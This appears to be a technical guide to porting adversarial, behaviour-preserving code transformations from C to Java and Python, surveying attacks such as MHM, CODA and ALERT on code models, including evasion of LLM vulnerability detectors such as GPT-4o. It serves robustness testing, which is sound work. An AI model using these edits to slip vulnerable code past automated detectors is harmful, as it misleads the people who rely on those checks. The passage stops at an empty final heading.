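# Porting adversarial code transformations from C to Java and Python

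## What adversarial code transformations are, and why many began in C

An adversarial code transformation is a change to a program's source code that preserves the program's behaviour but makes a neural model give a wrong answer about it. Developers use such models to flag vulnerable functions, find duplicated code and identify who wrote a program. Two programs that do the same thing should normally get the same answer, so a tester can rewrite a program without changing its behaviour, run the model again and count a changed answer as a fault.

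This C function adds up an array:

```c
int total(int a[], int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += a[i];
    return s;
}
```

Renaming the parameter `a` to `argc` gives:

```c
int total(int argc[], int n) {
    int s = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) s += argc[i];
    return s;
}
```

Both versions return the same sum for every array, but a model that has learned to rely on names may treat them differently. *Generating Adversarial Examples for Holding Robustness of Source Code Processing Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) opens with the same renaming, applied to another program, as a change that can mislead a classifier.

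### The formal problem

Call the model M, the program x and the correct answer y. The tester starts from a program that the model gets right, so M(x) = y, and looks for a second program x′ such that

x′ ∈ E(x) and M(x′) ≠ y

where E(x) is the set of programs that obey the grammar of the language and behave as x does. Tian, Chen and Jin (2023), in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models*, state the problem in nearly these terms. The program x′ is an adversarial example, and M is the victim model. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified starting programs for which the attack finds such an x′.

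Determining whether a program x′ belongs to E(x) is the hard part. Zhang and colleagues define membership by execution, requiring x and x′ to produce the same output on every legal input. Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all, so attacks rely on semantics-preserving rules, which rewrite code in ways that should preserve its behaviour by construction.

An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly and still have a photograph, but one wrong character can stop a program from compiling. To measure what happens when an attack ignores the need for valid code, Zhang and colleagues ran GeneticAttack, a word-replacement method for English text, on C and C++ programs. It changed the model's answer for 92.5% of the programs, but only 11.1% of those rewritten programs were valid code, so the true success rate was 10.3%.

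Some testers try to make a model give a particular wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) attacked code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. Given a Java sorting method, code2vec predicted "sort" with 98.54% confidence. To make it predict "contains" instead, they used an attack that renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`. The model then predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence.

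### Rules and ingredients

An attack consists of a transformation rule and an ingredient. The rule specifies a code pattern to match, its replacement, and the preconditions under which the replacement is safe. The ingredient is whatever must be filled in to apply the rule. In renaming, for example, the rule replaces every occurrence of one name with another, and the ingredient is the new name. A basic precondition is that the new name does not clash with an existing one.

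Dead code, meaning inserted code that never runs or whose result is never used, divides the same way. *Generalization-Enhanced Code Vulnerability Detection via Multi-Task Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes a C rule that declares a character array and never uses it. The rule needs a name for the array and a string to put in it, and the attack draws both at random from the dataset. The string is a line of C from another program. It cannot execute because it is in quotation marks, but its tokens are still part of the model's input.

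Yefet and colleagues used only renaming and dead code because they judged both safe to apply without analysing what the program means. Reordering statements requires proof that they are independent. Other attacks rewrite loops, branches and arithmetic, and *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and Wang, 2020) models an adversary who applies a sequence of transformations. The basic transformations have changed little. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) presents a new attack, Strike, that still combines structural changes with renaming.

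There are few transformation rules but almost unlimited ways to apply them, since nearly any valid identifier could serve as a new name. Attacks therefore differ largely in how they search these options.

### How attacks search for ingredients

What the tester can see of the victim model limits the search. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three situations.

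- In a white-box attack the tester has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would move the output. Yefet and colleagues worked this way. They held the model's weights fixed, took the gradient with respect to the variable name, picked the name it favoured, and repeated the step until the answer changed.
- In a query-based black-box attack the tester can only submit programs and look at the results. Some victims return a confidence score with each answer, which tells the tester whether an edit is helping. Others return the bare label, and the search then has much less to go on.
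- In a surrogate-based attack the tester finds edits on a model that is open to inspection, the surrogate, and then tries them on the victim.

The surrogate route depends on different models sharing weaknesses. For models that retrieve code in response to a query, *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) explicitly assumes that an edit that raises a snippet's score on a small, accessible model will probably also raise it on a larger, closed one. Yefet and colleagues note that if no suitable surrogate exists, an attacker can train an imitation of the victim model on its answers.

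The term "transfer-based" has two meanings, and an attack can fit one without fitting the other. Yang and colleagues use it for surrogate attacks. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a review of the testing literature, uses it for attacks that copy telling features from a differently labelled program into the target.

#### MHM

The Metropolis-Hastings Modifier, or MHM, is the renaming attack that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, and later attacks often use it as a baseline. It is a black-box method that needs confidence scores. One round goes as follows:

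1. Pick at random a variable or function that the program defines.
2. Pick a new name at random from a set of candidates, leaving out names that the program already defines.
3. Rename every occurrence and query the model.
4. Compute the ratio (1 − p′) / (1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in the correct answer before the renaming and p′ its confidence after.
5. Keep the renaming if the ratio exceeds a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise undo it.

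Suppose a renaming lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8. The ratio is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2, and MHM always keeps the change. If the confidence instead rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the ratio is 0.5 and MHM keeps the change half the time. Accepting some bad steps lets the search escape dead ends.

Zhang and colleagues tried MHM on two classifiers, with 1,000 correctly classified programs for each. It succeeded on 71.3% of the programs against an LSTM, a network that processes a program as a sequence of tokens, and on 92.1% against ASTNN, which works on the abstract syntax tree (the tree of constructs that a parser builds from source text). ASTNN was more accurate on unmodified code, at 98.2% against 92.9%, but neither its accuracy nor its use of the tree protected it. One likely reason the tree didn't help is that it still contains identifier names. When Zhang and colleagues added 2,000 adversarial examples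 to the training data and retrained both models from scratch, MHM's success rate fell to 46.4% against the LSTM and 54.7% against ASTNN.

#### CARROT and later searches

CARROT, a later attack, uses two rules, renaming and dead-code insertion. According to Tian and colleagues, it searches by hill climbing, choosing at each step the change that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct answer, guided by gradients and changes in the model's predictions. They argue that greedy searches like this tend to get stuck and that the constant querying is slow.

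The CODA attack narrows the search by borrowing code structures and variable names from programs that the model assigns to another class. In one example, CodeBERT labels a C sorting function "sort" with 96.52% confidence. CODA takes a palindrome checker from the training set, changes the sorting function's `for` loops to `while` loops like the checker's, and renames `a` and `n` to the checker's `t` and `len`. The function still sorts, but CodeBERT now labels it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

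Some searches are also designed to keep the resulting code readable. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022) introduces ALERT, which renames local variables as MHM does but looks for names that a developer might plausibly choose.

### The usual victims and tasks

Studies of these attacks often target the same three models, CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. Along with the code, GraphCodeBERT takes in a data-flow graph, which records where each variable's value comes from. All three models are pre-trained on large collections of code. A tester then fine-tunes one of them on a labelled dataset for a single task and attacks the fine-tuned model.

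Tian and colleagues fine-tuned all three models on five tasks. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among them on unmodified code.

| Task | What the model decides | Dataset | Language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | Whether a function is vulnerable | Devign | C | 63.65–63.83% |
| Clone detection | Whether two snippets do the same thing | BigCloneBench | Java | 96.97–98.08% |
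| Authorship attribution | Which of 66 people wrote the file | Google Code Jam | Python | 89.48–92.30% |
| Functionality classification | Which of 104 problems the program solves | Open Judge | C | 98.18–98.79% |
| Defect prediction | Whether the program is defective, and how | CodeChef | C/C++ | 81.54–84.37% |

Java and Python each appear once, with a task that no other language shares. If an attack does better on the Python row than on a C row, the cause could be the language, the task or the data. The vulnerability figures also need care because an accuracy of 64% on a two-way choice is not far above guessing, so some of the correct answers that an attack overturns may have been lucky guesses.

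Method naming, the task in Yefet and colleagues' experiments, is a common sixth. It suits Java, where almost all code sits inside named methods.

Large language models have since been attacked in the same way. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, asked models whether C and C++ functions were vulnerable, then applied five kinds of edit, including renaming, comments and dead branches. They optimised the edits on a surrogate model with 14 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two closed OpenAI models. At least one edit hid the flaw in 87.00% of the vulnerable functions that GPT-4o had detected, and in 44.04% of those that GPT-5-mini had detected. Sun and colleagues checked that the edited code parsed and, on a subset, that it compiled. They do not claim to have shown that it runs identically, so their guarantee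 is weaker than the one the formal definition requires.

### Why C came first

The available datasets largely explain why many adversarial code transformations began in C. A classifier needs thousands of labelled programs, and programming contests supply them with little extra work because each submission comes with a problem number that can serve as its label. Open Judge, the benchmark used for MHM, holds 52,000 C and C++ files, 500 for each of its 104 problems. CodeChef, another contest site, supplied the C and C++ programs for defect prediction. Devign takes its functions from two C projects. Vulnerability research still largely uses C. For example, the benchmark that Sun and colleagues assembled in 2026 combines three collections of C and C++ functions.

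Researchers used C and C++ tools because their datasets were in those languages. Zhang and colleagues filtered Open Judge with a C++ parser, and the ASTNN model they attacked gets its trees from pycparser, a parser for C. An attack that depends on such a parser runs only on C until someone replaces the parser. CARROT, for example, originally supported only C and C++, so Tian and colleagues had to extend it to Java and Python before they could compare it with CODA on all five tasks. Their CARROT results on clone detection and authorship attribution therefore come from a port.

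C was never the only starting point. Yefet and colleagues were attacking models of Java and C# in 2019, before MHM appeared.

### Rule, search method and edit

Moving an attack from C to another language can mean three separate things, and success with one says little about the others.

A transformation's rule may carry over from C to another language. Renaming a local variable, for example, makes sense in C, Java and Python, although its preconditions depend on each language's scoping rules. The unused character array needs a new declaration in Java and has no exact equivalent in Python, which does not declare variables by type. One of Sun and colleagues' edits hides text in a disabled preprocessor block, but neither Java nor Python has a standard preprocessor.

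The search method may carry over to other languages. MHM's acceptance ratio contains nothing specific to C. It needs a list of names, a way to replace them and a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues also observe that C, C++ and Python have similar rules for spelling identifiers. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) shows that the change can be small. Its attack, ACCENT, runs the same renaming search on Java and Python, using the parser Javalang to extract names from Java code and Python's own `ast` library to extract them from Python code.

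The particular edit may carry over, so that the same new name or inserted line might fool a model in a second language, but this is the most doubtful of the three. An edit can be illegal in the new language, as with `lambda`, which is an ordinary variable name in C but a reserved word in Python. A legal edit may also stop working, because its effect depends on what the victim model learned in training. In one Open Judge program, MHM changed the model's answer by renaming `sushu` to `maxindex`. *Sushu* is the Chinese word for a prime number written in Latin letters, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the effect to the name's strong correlation with programs about primes in that dataset. A model trained on Java from other sources would be unlikely to have learned that correlation. The surrogate results of Sun and colleagues show edits transferring from one model to another, but only in C and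 C++, which leaves open whether the same edits would work in Java or Python.

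## Sorting the C rules by what happens to them in Java and Python

The tester starts a port by sorting every C rule into one of four groups. This is done separately for Java and Python, because the same rule often belongs in different groups for the two languages.

- Syntax only: the rule works as it does in C, and the tester at most rewrites its pattern and replacement in the new syntax.
- Extra precondition: the language has the constructs, but the rewrite can go wrong in ways that C rules out, so the rule needs another check.
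- No counterpart: the language lacks the construct that the rule looks for or the one it produces.
- Target-only rule: Java or Python offers two interchangeable ways of writing something that C does not, and the tester writes a new rule to fill the gap.

The table sorts sixteen rules this way. It names only one extra precondition per cell, though several of these rules need more.

| Rule | C form | Java | Python |
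|---|---|---|---|
| Rename a local variable | `a` to `argc` | Extra precondition: no nested block declares the new name | Extra precondition: no `global` or `nonlocal` statement affects the name |
| Swap the branches of an `if` | Negate the condition | Syntax only | Syntax only |
| Turn `for` into `while` | Move the counter out of the header | Syntax only | Extra precondition: the body does not change the counter |
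| Turn `while` into `for` | `while (c)` to `for (; c; )` | Syntax only | No counterpart |
| Swap the sides of a comparison | `a < b` to `b > a` | Extra precondition: neither side has side effects | Extra precondition: both sides have built-in types |
| Add zero | `x` to `x + 0` | Extra precondition: `x` is a number | Extra precondition: `x` is a number |
| Expand an increment | `i++;` to `i += 1;` | Syntax only | No counterpart |
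| Insert a branch that never runs | `if (0) { ... }` | Extra precondition: the compiler accepts the guard (`while (false)` is an error) | Extra precondition: the branch assigns to no name that the function reads from outside |
| Split a declaration | `int a, b;` to two lines | Syntax only | Target-only rule: split or join `a, b = 1, 2` |
| Swap output calls | `printf` to C++ `cout` | Target-only rule: `printf` to `print` | Target-only rule: `print` to `sys.stdout.write` |
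| Add or remove a type alias | `typedef` | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Replace a constant with a macro | `#define` | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Replace an index with a pointer | `arr[i]` to `*(arr + i)` | No counterpart | No counterpart |
| Loop over elements, not indexes | None | Target-only rule: enhanced `for` | Target-only rule: `for x in a` |
| Turn a loop into a comprehension | None | None | Target-only rule |
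| Chain two comparisons | None | None | Target-only rule |

A rule that works in both directions needs a separate entry for each, because a port may keep only one. Java's `for` and `while` loops are as interchangeable as C's. A Python `for` statement loops over an iterable and cannot just test a condition, so a Python port keeps only the rewrite from `for` to `while`.

### An example from each group

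Swapping the branches of an `if` needs only new syntax. In C, the rule turns the first line below into the second:

```c
if (k == 0) { s = a; } else { s = b; }
if (!(k == 0)) { s = b; } else { s = a; }
```

In Python the result is:

```python
if not (k == 0):
    s = b
else:
    s = a
```

Negating the whole condition is safer than changing `==` to `!=`, because a Python class can define those two operators independently.

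Before adding zero to `x`, the Java and Python ports must check that `x` is a number. In C, `x + 0` equals `x` for any integer. Java also uses `+` to join strings, so if `x` is the string "7", then `x + 0` is "70". Python raises an error for the same expression. The check is easy in Java, where the declaration usually gives the type. Python functions often don't state their types, so the tool has to infer them or skip the site.

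Replacing an array index with a pointer works in C because the language defines `arr[i]` as `*(arr + i)`. The rule has no counterpart in Java or Python, which lack pointer arithmetic. Type aliases also don't carry over to ordinary local variables in Python. Python can bind a second name to a class, but these variables have no declared type for the alias to replace.

The increment operator can cause a silent error in Python. `i++` is a syntax error, but `++i` is legal. Python parses it as two plus signs in front of `i` and leaves the variable unchanged. A rule that turns `i += 1` into `++i` would produce a program that parses but may loop forever.

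Java's enhanced `for` loop gives a target-only rule. These two lines compute the same sum:

```java
for (int i = 0; i < a.length; i++) s += a[i];
for (int x : a) s += x;
```

The rewrite is safe only if the body uses `i` for nothing except reading `a[i]`.

Python offers more rules of this kind. `lo <= x and x <= hi` can become `lo <= x <= hi`. The chained form also compiles in C, but there it compares the result of `lo <= x`, which is 0 or 1, with `hi`. The Java compiler rejects it for numeric variables. Tuple unpacking lets `a, b = b, a` replace a three-line exchange through a temporary variable. A comprehension can replace a loop that builds a list:

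```python
out = []
for x in xs:
    out.append(x * x)

out = [x * x for x in xs]
```

### How much of the common practice carries over

The rules with no counterpart are mostly ones that few researchers use. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) catalogues 94 rules from 28 publications. Variable renaming appears in 25 of the 28, adding dead code in 12, adding an unused variable in 10, and converting `for` to `while` or the reverse in 9 each. Rules for macros, for namespaces and for exchanging indexes for pointers appear in one publication each, and rules that add or undo a type alias appear in no more than three.

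The catalogue has no rules for comprehensions, tuple unpacking or chained comparisons, so a tester who wants to transform these Python features will probably have to write the rules from scratch.

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* reports a similar pattern from a different sample, covering 45 studies and 121 transformations. The last column of the table below adds what usually happens to each family when it is ported.

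| Family | Share of studies | In a port |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier renaming | 86.5% | Extra preconditions in both languages |
| Dead code insertion | 64.5% | Extra preconditions in both languages |
| Control flow | 58% | Mostly syntax in Java, mixed in Python |
| Data representation | 50% | Mostly extra preconditions, some rules lost |
| Small rewrites, such as expanding `a += b` | 36% | Mostly syntax in Java, mixed in Python |
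| Changes to functions and their arguments | 24.5% | Extra preconditions in both languages |
| Miscellaneous, including whitespace and braces | 20% | Mixed, as Python has no braces to add and its indentation has meaning |
| Comments | 6% | Syntax only |
| Library calls (API) | 6% | No direct counterpart |

Two of these shares are uncertain, because the review's text gives 45.5% for data representation and 9% for comments. The ranking is nearly the same whichever figures are used.

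The two totals, 94 and 121, are not comparable because the works differ in what they count as a separate rule. Hort and colleagues count variable renaming once, however the attack picks the new name. The review lists 15 kinds of identifier renaming and separates, for example, similar words from random strings. Many of these entries are therefore the same rule with a different way of choosing names, and that rule has to be ported correctly only once.

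The review describes its library-call family only for C and C++, with swaps such as `printf` for `cout`. These rules are lost in the port, but only 6% of the studies used them.

A port may also be unnecessary. Hort and colleagues found shared code for 19 of the 28 publications they examined. Twelve of those 19 rule sets handle Java, eight handle Python and six handle C or C++, so a tester may find a usable Java rule set ready-made. Nine of the 19 cover a single language, if C and C++ count as one. Only two cover C, Java and Python: ALERT, which only renames variables, and NatGen.

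### Three rule sets compared

Three of the shared rule sets show different ways of dealing with language coverage.

| Rule set | Languages | Size in the original paper | Rules counted by Hort and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiring and colleagues | C, C++ | 36 transformers | 24 |
| RoPGen | C, C++, Java | 23 style attributes | 26 |
| NatGen | C, C#, Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python, Ruby | 6 classes | 8 |

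The sizes differ because the original papers count different things. The 36 transformers, for instance, include both directions of many two-way rules.

#### A set for C and C++ only

Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, attacked models that identify a program's author. They built their rules on Clang, a compiler front end for the C family, and tested them on C++ contest programs. The rules fall into five families:

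- Five control rules exchange loop types, split `if` conditions or move a block into its own function.
- Fourteen declaration rules change types, add or remove type aliases, delete unused code or move a loop variable's declaration.
- Nine API rules switch between C and C++ input and output, or between files and the console.
- Four template rules add names, header files, global declarations and type aliases, copied from the target author's code where samples exist.
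- Four miscellaneous rules add or remove braces and change `return` statements.

None of the nine API rules works as written in Java or Python. These rules mattered more in this attack than one would expect from the review's 6%. When Quiring and colleagues made one programmer's code pass for another's, API rules accounted for 29.90% of the transformations used against one attribution model and 19.60% against the other. Control rules, most of which carry over easily, accounted for less than 10% against either model.

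How much losing a rule matters therefore depends on the task. An author's choice between `printf` and `cout` is a personal habit, so authorship models can learn from it. The choice is less useful to a model that identifies which problem a program solves. A tester who ports an authorship attack should write input and output rules specific to the target language early on, such as one that swaps `Scanner` and `BufferedReader` in Java.

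Leaving a rule set unported also limits later comparisons. *RoPGen* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested the attack by Quiring and colleagues alongside two new ones. It used two Java datasets, but the older attack handled only C and C++, so the results table has dashes for that attack in the Java columns.

#### A set that shrinks for Java

RoPGen is a method for training authorship models to resist such attacks. Li and colleagues started from 23 attributes of coding style, each of which a rule can change from one value to another. The loop attribute, for example, can be `for` or `while`. All 23 attributes apply to C++ and 20 to C, but only 13 apply to Java.

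The 13 attributes they kept for Java cover:

- how the author forms identifiers, and which names the author gives to temporary and other local variables
- where the author declares and initialises variables, and whether one statement declares several
- how the author writes assignments and increments
- which classes the program imports
- which loop and conditional structures the author uses, and whether an `if` combines several conditions
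- how long or deeply nested the functions are.

The Java port drops ten rules. Seven apply to both C and C++: global declarations, pointer access to arrays, user-defined data types, macros, `return 0` in the main function, stream redirection, and the choice between static and dynamic memory allocation. Three apply only to C++: namespaces, the synchronisation of C and C++ streams, and the choice between C and C++ library functions.

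RoPGen added no attribute that exists only in Java. The closest is one that covers header files in C and C++ and imported classes in Java. RoPGen's Java set is therefore roughly the C++ set with some attributes removed, although some of the removed attributes correspond to similar features in Java. For example, a Java class can hold constants in `static final` fields, and Java programmers can choose between several ways of reading input.

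The remaining attributes still gave the attack plenty to change. On Java contest programs, Li and colleagues found that most rewritten programs involved six attributes: three about names, and one each about the place of declarations, the imports and the shape of functions. All six also apply to C++. They left Python and other languages to later work.

#### A small set for eight languages

Chakraborty, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *NatGen*, wrote their rules to produce training data. They rewrote ordinary code into an odd but equivalent form, then trained a model to restore the original. Attacks can use the same rules. There are six classes:

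1. Exchange `for` and `while` loops.
2. Insert a block that never runs, copied from the same program.
3. Swap the branches of an `if` and negate its condition.
4. Swap the sides of a comparison.
5. Introduce confusing code, by merging `i = j; j += 1;` into `i = j++;` or by replacing an `if` with a conditional expression.
6. Rename variables to `VAR_1`, `VAR_2` and so on.

To cover eight languages, the set leaves out much of what the larger sets change. It has no rules for data types, the layout of declarations, imports, library calls or the division of a program into functions. Most of Quiring and colleagues' rules and many of RoPGen's attributes fall in those areas.

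Even this small set does not fit Python completely. Python has a conditional expression, `p if c else q`, but no equivalent of `i = j++` or `for (; c; )`.

NatGen's way of choosing rules can hide such gaps. The tool parses a program, finds where the rules fit, and picks at random from those that fit somewhere. If a rule never fits Python code, the tool chooses the other rules more often and reports no error. The same rule list can therefore produce a different mix of edits in each language. A tester who compares languages should record how often each rule was used.

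For a comparison between languages, a small common set of rules is easier to defend, because code in every language gets the same kinds of edit. To find as many faults as possible in a Java or Python model, it makes sense to add the rules that exist only for the target language.

### Applicability

Some rules port perfectly but change almost nothing, because the dataset rarely contains the code they match. A rule's applicability is the share of programs with at least one place where it can be used.

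Hort and colleagues measured how many rules were usable on each of the 2,732 C functions in the Devign test set. They took rules from the three sets above and from Risse and Böhme (2023). *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, the 2023 paper, implemented 11 transformations for testing vulnerability detectors. Sixteen rules passed a manual audit for preserving behaviour. On average, 6.3 of the 16 were usable on a function, with a range from 4 to 12.

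The rules varied widely in how many functions they fitted. Four rules, which change whitespace, comments or dead code, fitted every function. A RoPGen rule about initialising variables fitted 60% of them. The others fitted rarely, and some were usable only three times in the whole test set. The four universal rules account for 4 of the average 6.3 usable rules per function, and the other twelve account for about 2.3.

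A rule used alone can change the model's answer only for functions it applies to. If it fits 3 of 2,732 functions, it can change the answer for at most 0.11% of them, but porting it may take as much work as porting a rule that fits every function.

The figure also depends on how the dataset divides up code. Devign consists of single functions, so Hort and colleagues could not use rules that add imports, change the main function or need several functions at once. Some of the rules by Quiring and colleagues also need a second file that shows the style to imitate. The same limits apply in Java and Python. For example, RoPGen's import attribute is useful on whole Java files from a programming contest, but a dataset of isolated Java methods has no imports for it to change.

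How often a rule applies in C is a poor guide to how often it will apply in Java or Python, because programmers use the same constructs at different rates in each language. Python gained its nearest equivalent of `switch`, the `match` statement, only in version 3.10, so a rule that rewrites `match` statements will have nothing to change in older code. Before porting a rule, a tester can estimate with little effort how often it will apply by parsing the target dataset and counting the places that fit the rule's pattern. That count is an upper limit, since the rule's preconditions will exclude some of those places.

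## Choosing parsers and rewriting tools

To apply a rule, a tool must parse the program, find the places that match the rule's pattern and write out the changed code. A tester can use either one parser for C, Java and Python or a separate toolchain for each language.

Two parsers, tree-sitter and srcML, support C, Java and Python. Tree-sitter builds a concrete syntax tree, which has a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. According to Tree-sitter's *Introduction*, each node stores its start and end position in bytes, so a tool can replace a node's text without changing the rest of the file. srcML converts source code to XML and back, and preserves whitespace, comments and preprocessor lines. Full Python support requires srcML 1.1.0, released in August 2025, or later.

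Tree-sitter can parse all three languages, but it has a separate grammar for each. A function call is a `call_expression` in the C grammar, a `method_invocation` in the Java grammar and a `call` in the Python grammar, so the tester writes each pattern three times. The code that walks the tree and edits the text can be reused.

Tools for a single language often provide more than syntax. Some provide name binding, which links each use of a name to its declaration, and some work out the type of each expression.

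| Tool | Languages | Information | Needs code that compiles? | Comments and layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree-sitter | C, Java, Python, many others | Syntax | No | Keeps both if the tool edits the original text |
| srcML | C, C++, C#, Java, Python | Syntax | No | Keeps both |
| Clang | C, C++ | Syntax, binding, types | Yes, for reliable types | Keeps both if the tool edits the original text |
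| Spoon | Java | Syntax, binding, types | No, but missing libraries leave gaps in the types | Keeps comments; keeps layout only in a special printing mode |
| JavaParser | Java | Syntax; binding and types through an add-on | No, but the add-on needs the libraries | Keeps comments; keeps layout only with a special printer |
| `ast` | Python | Syntax | No, but the code must parse | Loses both |
| Astor | Python | None of its own; prints `ast` trees | No, but the code must parse | Loses both |
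| LibCST | Python | Syntax and binding; types through an external checker | No, but the code must parse | Keeps both |

Tree-sitter or srcML is the better base for a comparison between languages, because the tool then edits text the same way in every language. Neither resolves types, so for rules that depend on them, a port can get the types from a compiler and make the edits with tree-sitter.

### What a syntax-only parser cannot decide

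In C, the meaning of a line can depend on whether a name is a type or a variable:

```c
a * b;
(a) + b;
```

In C, if `a` is a variable, `a * b;` multiplies `a` by `b` and discards the result, and `(a) + b;` adds them. If a `typedef` has made `a` a type, `a * b;` declares a pointer called `b`, and `(a) + b;` converts `+b` to type `a`. The `typedef` is often in a header file that the parser never reads.

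This makes several rules unsafe. Swapping the sides of `(a) + b` gives `b + (a)`, which does not compile if `a` is a type. A rule that deletes statements with no effect could delete the declaration of `b`. A renaming rule could rename a type in one function but not where it is defined.

Clang resolves these cases when it has the headers. *NATGVD* uses it in an attack on C and C++ vulnerability detectors, in which Rath, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *NATGVD*, split long assignments into steps. One of their examples turns `val = ((cbp >> (5 - i)) & 1);` into:

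```c
int temp_0 = 5 - i;
int temp_1 = cbp >> temp_0;
int temp_2 = temp_1 & 1;
val = temp_2;
```

The tool has to work out a type for each temporary variable. If `cbp` were a 64-bit integer and the mask were wider than `1`, declaring `temp_1` as an `int` could cut off bits that the result needs, even though the syntax tree would look the same.

In Java, syntax does not settle which version of an overloaded method a call selects. The compiler chooses by the types of the arguments, so a small edit can redirect the call:

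```java
char c = 'a';
System.out.println(c);      // prints a
System.out.println(c + 0);  // prints 97
```

A rule that adds zero to a variable must check for more than a numeric type, because Java counts `char` as numeric. Adding zero to a `char` produces an `int`, so `println` prints a number instead of a character. Rules that change a variable's type can also change which method Java calls. On a list, `remove(i)` deletes the item at position `i` if `i` is an `int`, but deletes the first item equal to `i` if `i` is an `Integer`. Renaming one of two overloaded methods is also unsafe unless the tool can identify which calls refer to that method. Spoon can do this, as can JavaParser with its symbol solver add-on, if the tester supplies the libraries.

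In Python, even a complete program may not determine the type of an operand. The expression `a + b` adds numbers but joins strings and lists, so swapping the operands is safe for `2 + 3` but changes the result of `"ab" + "cd"`. A function's parameters may have different types on different calls, and Python does not enforce type annotations. The cautious choice is to apply type-dependent rules only where the code fixes the type, as with a number literal or the result of `len()`. The rules then apply in fewer places, but this avoids counting a broken program as a successful attack.

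Rules such as swapping the branches of an `if` need no type information. Renaming a local variable needs name binding, which a tester can often build from the syntax tree by following the language's scope rules. Python's standard `symtable` module also reports the scope of each name.

### Functions that do not compile

A single function cut from its project, like those in Devign, usually depends on code elsewhere in that project:

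```c
int check(Packet *p) {
    if (p->len < MIN_LEN) FAIL(p);
    return 0;
}
```

A compiler given only these lines has no definition of `Packet`, `MIN_LEN` or `FAIL`. `FAIL` could be a macro that contains a `return`, so even the function's control flow is uncertain.

An isolated Java method has the same problem, and it also needs a class around it. Python functions usually compile alone because Python looks up most outside names only when the code runs, but calling one fails at the first missing name. Python snippets can still fail to parse if they use Python 2 syntax, such as `print x`, or if a method keeps the indentation it had inside its class.

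A tester has several ways to work with such code:

- **Compare parse errors before and after the edit.** Tree-sitter returns a tree even for broken code. It marks text it cannot recognise with an ERROR node and a token it had to supply with a MISSING node. A search for ERROR nodes does not find MISSING ones, so the tester must search for both. Unusual macros can cause errors in the original function, so the test should be whether the edit adds new ones.
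- **Add the missing declarations.** Wrapping a Java method in an empty class, or declaring `Packet` as a structure with a `len` field, may be enough for the compiler. The added types are guesses, so they cannot show that a type-dependent rule is safe.
- **Go back to the project.** Building the original version gives the real types, but this takes a lot of work. Big-Vul, another common vulnerability dataset, draws on 348 GitHub projects.
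- **Use only rules that need no types.** This is the cheapest option, at the cost of a smaller rule set.

A clean parse is weak evidence that an edit is valid. *ReCode*, a 2022 benchmark for models that write Python, illustrates its dead-code rule with an insertion that passes a syntax-tree check but fails to compile. In this example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, place the following lines before a loop:

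```python
if False:
    break
```

The lines fit Python's grammar, but current versions of Python reject a `break` outside a loop, even in a branch that never runs. Any completion of that function would then fail its tests. Python's built-in `compile()` catches the mistake without running the code or needing its imports, but parsing with `ast` alone misses it.

Rath and colleagues take another approach and skip any sample that Clang cannot parse into a valid tree. They report that all their transformed Devign files compiled, and they found no change in behaviour when they compared 100 files by hand. The compilation result covers only the samples that Clang could parse. A tester who filters this way should report how many functions remain in each language, since the discarded ones may be longer or depend more heavily on macros.

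### The reformatting trap

Some tools write code by printing the whole tree afresh. This changes the layout of the program even when no rule applies. Take this Python function:

```python
def label(n, limit = 0x10):
    # short names only
    if (n > limit):
        return "long"

    return "ok"
```

Parsing it with `ast.parse` and printing it with `ast.unparse` gives:

```python
def label(n, limit=16):
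    if n > limit:
        return 'long'
    return 'ok'
```

The comment, the blank line and the extra parentheses are gone. The spacing around the default value and the quotation marks have changed, and `0x10` has become `16`. The function behaves the same, and no transformation rule has been applied to it.

This is normal for the tool. CPython's tests for the printer, in *test unparse*, parse a program, print it, parse the output, and compare the two trees rather than the two texts. The older Python 2.7 printer had similar effects. When run on its own source file, it removed the comments and altered the docstrings, according to pym's *Python's Unparser*.

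Layout changes like these can affect a model's output. Wang and colleagues asked nine code-generation models to complete half-written Python functions, then changed only the layout, for example by adding blank lines or replacing spaces with tabs. The share of problems solved fell on average by 43.30% on one benchmark and 45.73% on the other, relative to the original score. These are worst-case figures, because a problem counted as solved only if the model succeeded on every variant. A single reprint would probably lower the score less, and the models date from 2022 or earlier, but the drop is large enough that a tester cannot assume reprinting has no effect.

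The solution is a control run, in which the tool parses and prints each program without transforming it. If P(x) is the printed original and T(x) is the transformed program from the same printer, an attack should count as successful only when

M(P(x)) = y and M(T(x)) ≠ y

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 Python functions correctly, and printing them without renaming, as a control, changes 60 of those answers. After renaming and printing, 200 answers are wrong, including 50 of the 60, so the apparent success rate is 20%. Excluding the 60 functions affected by printing alone leaves 940, and renaming changes the answer for 150 of them, or 16.0%.

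The control matters even more when the tools differ between languages, as in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' work, which used Spoon for Java and Astor for Python. If the C port edits text in place and the Python port uses Astor, the Python results include a reformatting effect that the C results lack, and Python models may look weaker than they are. If a tool preserves layout, the control's output should match its input byte for byte.

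### Rules written by language models

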